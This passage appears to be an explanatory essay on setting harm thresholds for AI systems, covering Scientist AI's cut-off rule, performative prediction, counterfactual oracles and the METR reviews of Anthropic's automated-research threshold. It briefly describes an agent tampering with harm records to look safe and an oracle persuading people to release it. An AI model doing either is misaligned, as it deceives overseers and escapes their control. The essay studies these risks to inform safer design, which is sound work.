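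Data may not show which meaning of harm is right. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. An agent that tampered with the records would look safe under the second theory. If α is small enough, both theories remain in the plausible set, and designers can add tampering to the definition of harm so that the rule blocks the first attempt. They have to anticipate tampering to do this, just as the hospitals had to ask whether a score for medical need was predicting illness or cost.

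Choosing the cut-off also involves choosing a scale. The 2026 rule compares the risk if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it, in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the risk goes from 1 to 2 in a million or from 10% to 18%. The rule therefore treats one extra case in a million like eight extra cases in a hundred, which people may not want. It also assumes that withholding is the cautious option. If a doctor asks about a drug dose in an emergency, getting no answer may be the greater danger. Bengio and colleagues agree that such situations need a separate analysis.

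A second limit applies to the total risk from everything the system releases, because the risks of individual answers can each be acceptable and still add up to too much. The paper leaves it to future designers to divide the total allowed risk among individual answers.

This division of labour is close to the one Jeffrey proposed for scientists, who would report probabilities and leave decisions to others. But a probability also depends on the prior weights. Suppose a theory implies that the patch will certainly cause an outage, and the data multiply its odds by 20. If its prior weight was 1 in 1,000, its weight is now about 2%, and a cut-off of 0.1% blocks the patch. If its prior weight was 1 in 100,000, its weight is now about 0.02%, and the patch goes ahead. More data would eventually reduce the difference, but disasters are rare, so there is little data about them. Whoever chooses the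 prior may therefore determine whether the patch goes ahead, even if the people who set the cut-off have never seen that prior.

No choice of cut-off removes every error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't establish how often mistakes happen in practice, but people still have to decide whether they prefer mistakes that block permitted outputs or mistakes that allow forbidden ones.

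### Predictions that change what they predict

A model that can't act still has effects, because people act on its predictions. Suppose depositors trust a model that forecasts whether their bank will fail. If the published risk is 2%, they stay calm and the true risk is 2%. If the published risk is 90%, they withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, but publishing the second would make the bank much more likely to fail.

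Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as performative prediction. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they looked for stable points, where predictions match the outcomes that result when people act on them. The bank example has two stable points, but some situations have none. Suppose a factory takes precautions whenever its forecast accident risk is at least 10%, and these cut the actual risk from 30% to 1%. No published forecast can then be right, because a forecast of 10% or more lowers the risk to 1%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 30%.

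Checking accuracy is therefore not enough. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor's probabilities can match outcomes under very strict tests while its overall error is the highest possible. For instance, if a forecast of 50% causes an event to happen half the time, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, even though a different forecast might have made the event almost certain not to happen.

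AI researchers had worried about a more deliberate version of this. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) discusses oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. It points out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a skilful one might persuade people to release it. One remedy it proposes is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Limiting a model to giving a probability of harm is a similar restriction, since it is hard to manipulate someone with a single number, but a wrong number can still lead to a dangerous action being allowed.

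Their other remedy is to reward only predictions that nobody reads. A random device might hide one answer in a hundred from the users, and the system is rewarded for accuracy only on the hidden answers. Since the system can't predict which answers will be hidden, its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the effects of an answer that people read no longer influence the reward.

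In the examples, the unread forecast for the bank is 2%, and publishing it does no damage. The unread forecast for the factory is 30%, and when managers read it, they take precautions that make it wrong. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), we should want a warning to have this effect.

With this method, people lose the warning whenever the device hides it, and they can't ask questions whose answer depends on publication, such as how a market will react to the forecast itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the first problem by hiding answers only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning.

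A rule that blocks actions also makes estimates of harm hard to check. To check an estimate the rule doesn't read, someone would have to let the action go ahead with no estimate to stop it, which defeats the purpose if the action is dangerous. If the rule does read the estimate, and a high one leads to a block, nobody learns whether the harm would have happened. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid.

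Scientist AI's designers instead treat releasing a prediction as an intervention that may cause later events, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also does. The model can estimate those effects, but they don't influence its training. If several forecasts would each come true once released, separate code chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, that code would publish 2%. This moves the choice from the model to people, who must decide whether depositors should get the reassuring forecast.

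The effects of old predictions may enter a later model's data as ordinary observations. The design forbids selecting models by the results of using them, but a company could do so unintentionally. If customers complain that a model blocks too much and the company replaces it with a more permissive one, the consequences of the old model's predictions have influenced which model the company uses.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

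AI companies also apply cut-offs to their own research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for AI systems that automate research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

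Anthropic can meet the second condition if it either observes or expects the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark results measure models that already exist, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

In a May review, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had already said that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

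Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report, and Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, which readers would be unlikely to infer from "less than two".

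These estimates are too uncertain for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the threshold could be met even though this factor is below two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

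The public can't judge most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers' research, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

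On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

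Anthropic wrote this rule, produced the forecast and judged whether the forecast met the threshold. METR could examine much of the evidence but had no authority to decide. The rule also does less than one that blocks an action. The measures Zinner describes include recording critical development work, doing more security research and testing, and publishing risk reports for outside review, but none of them automatically stops the training of a new model. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.
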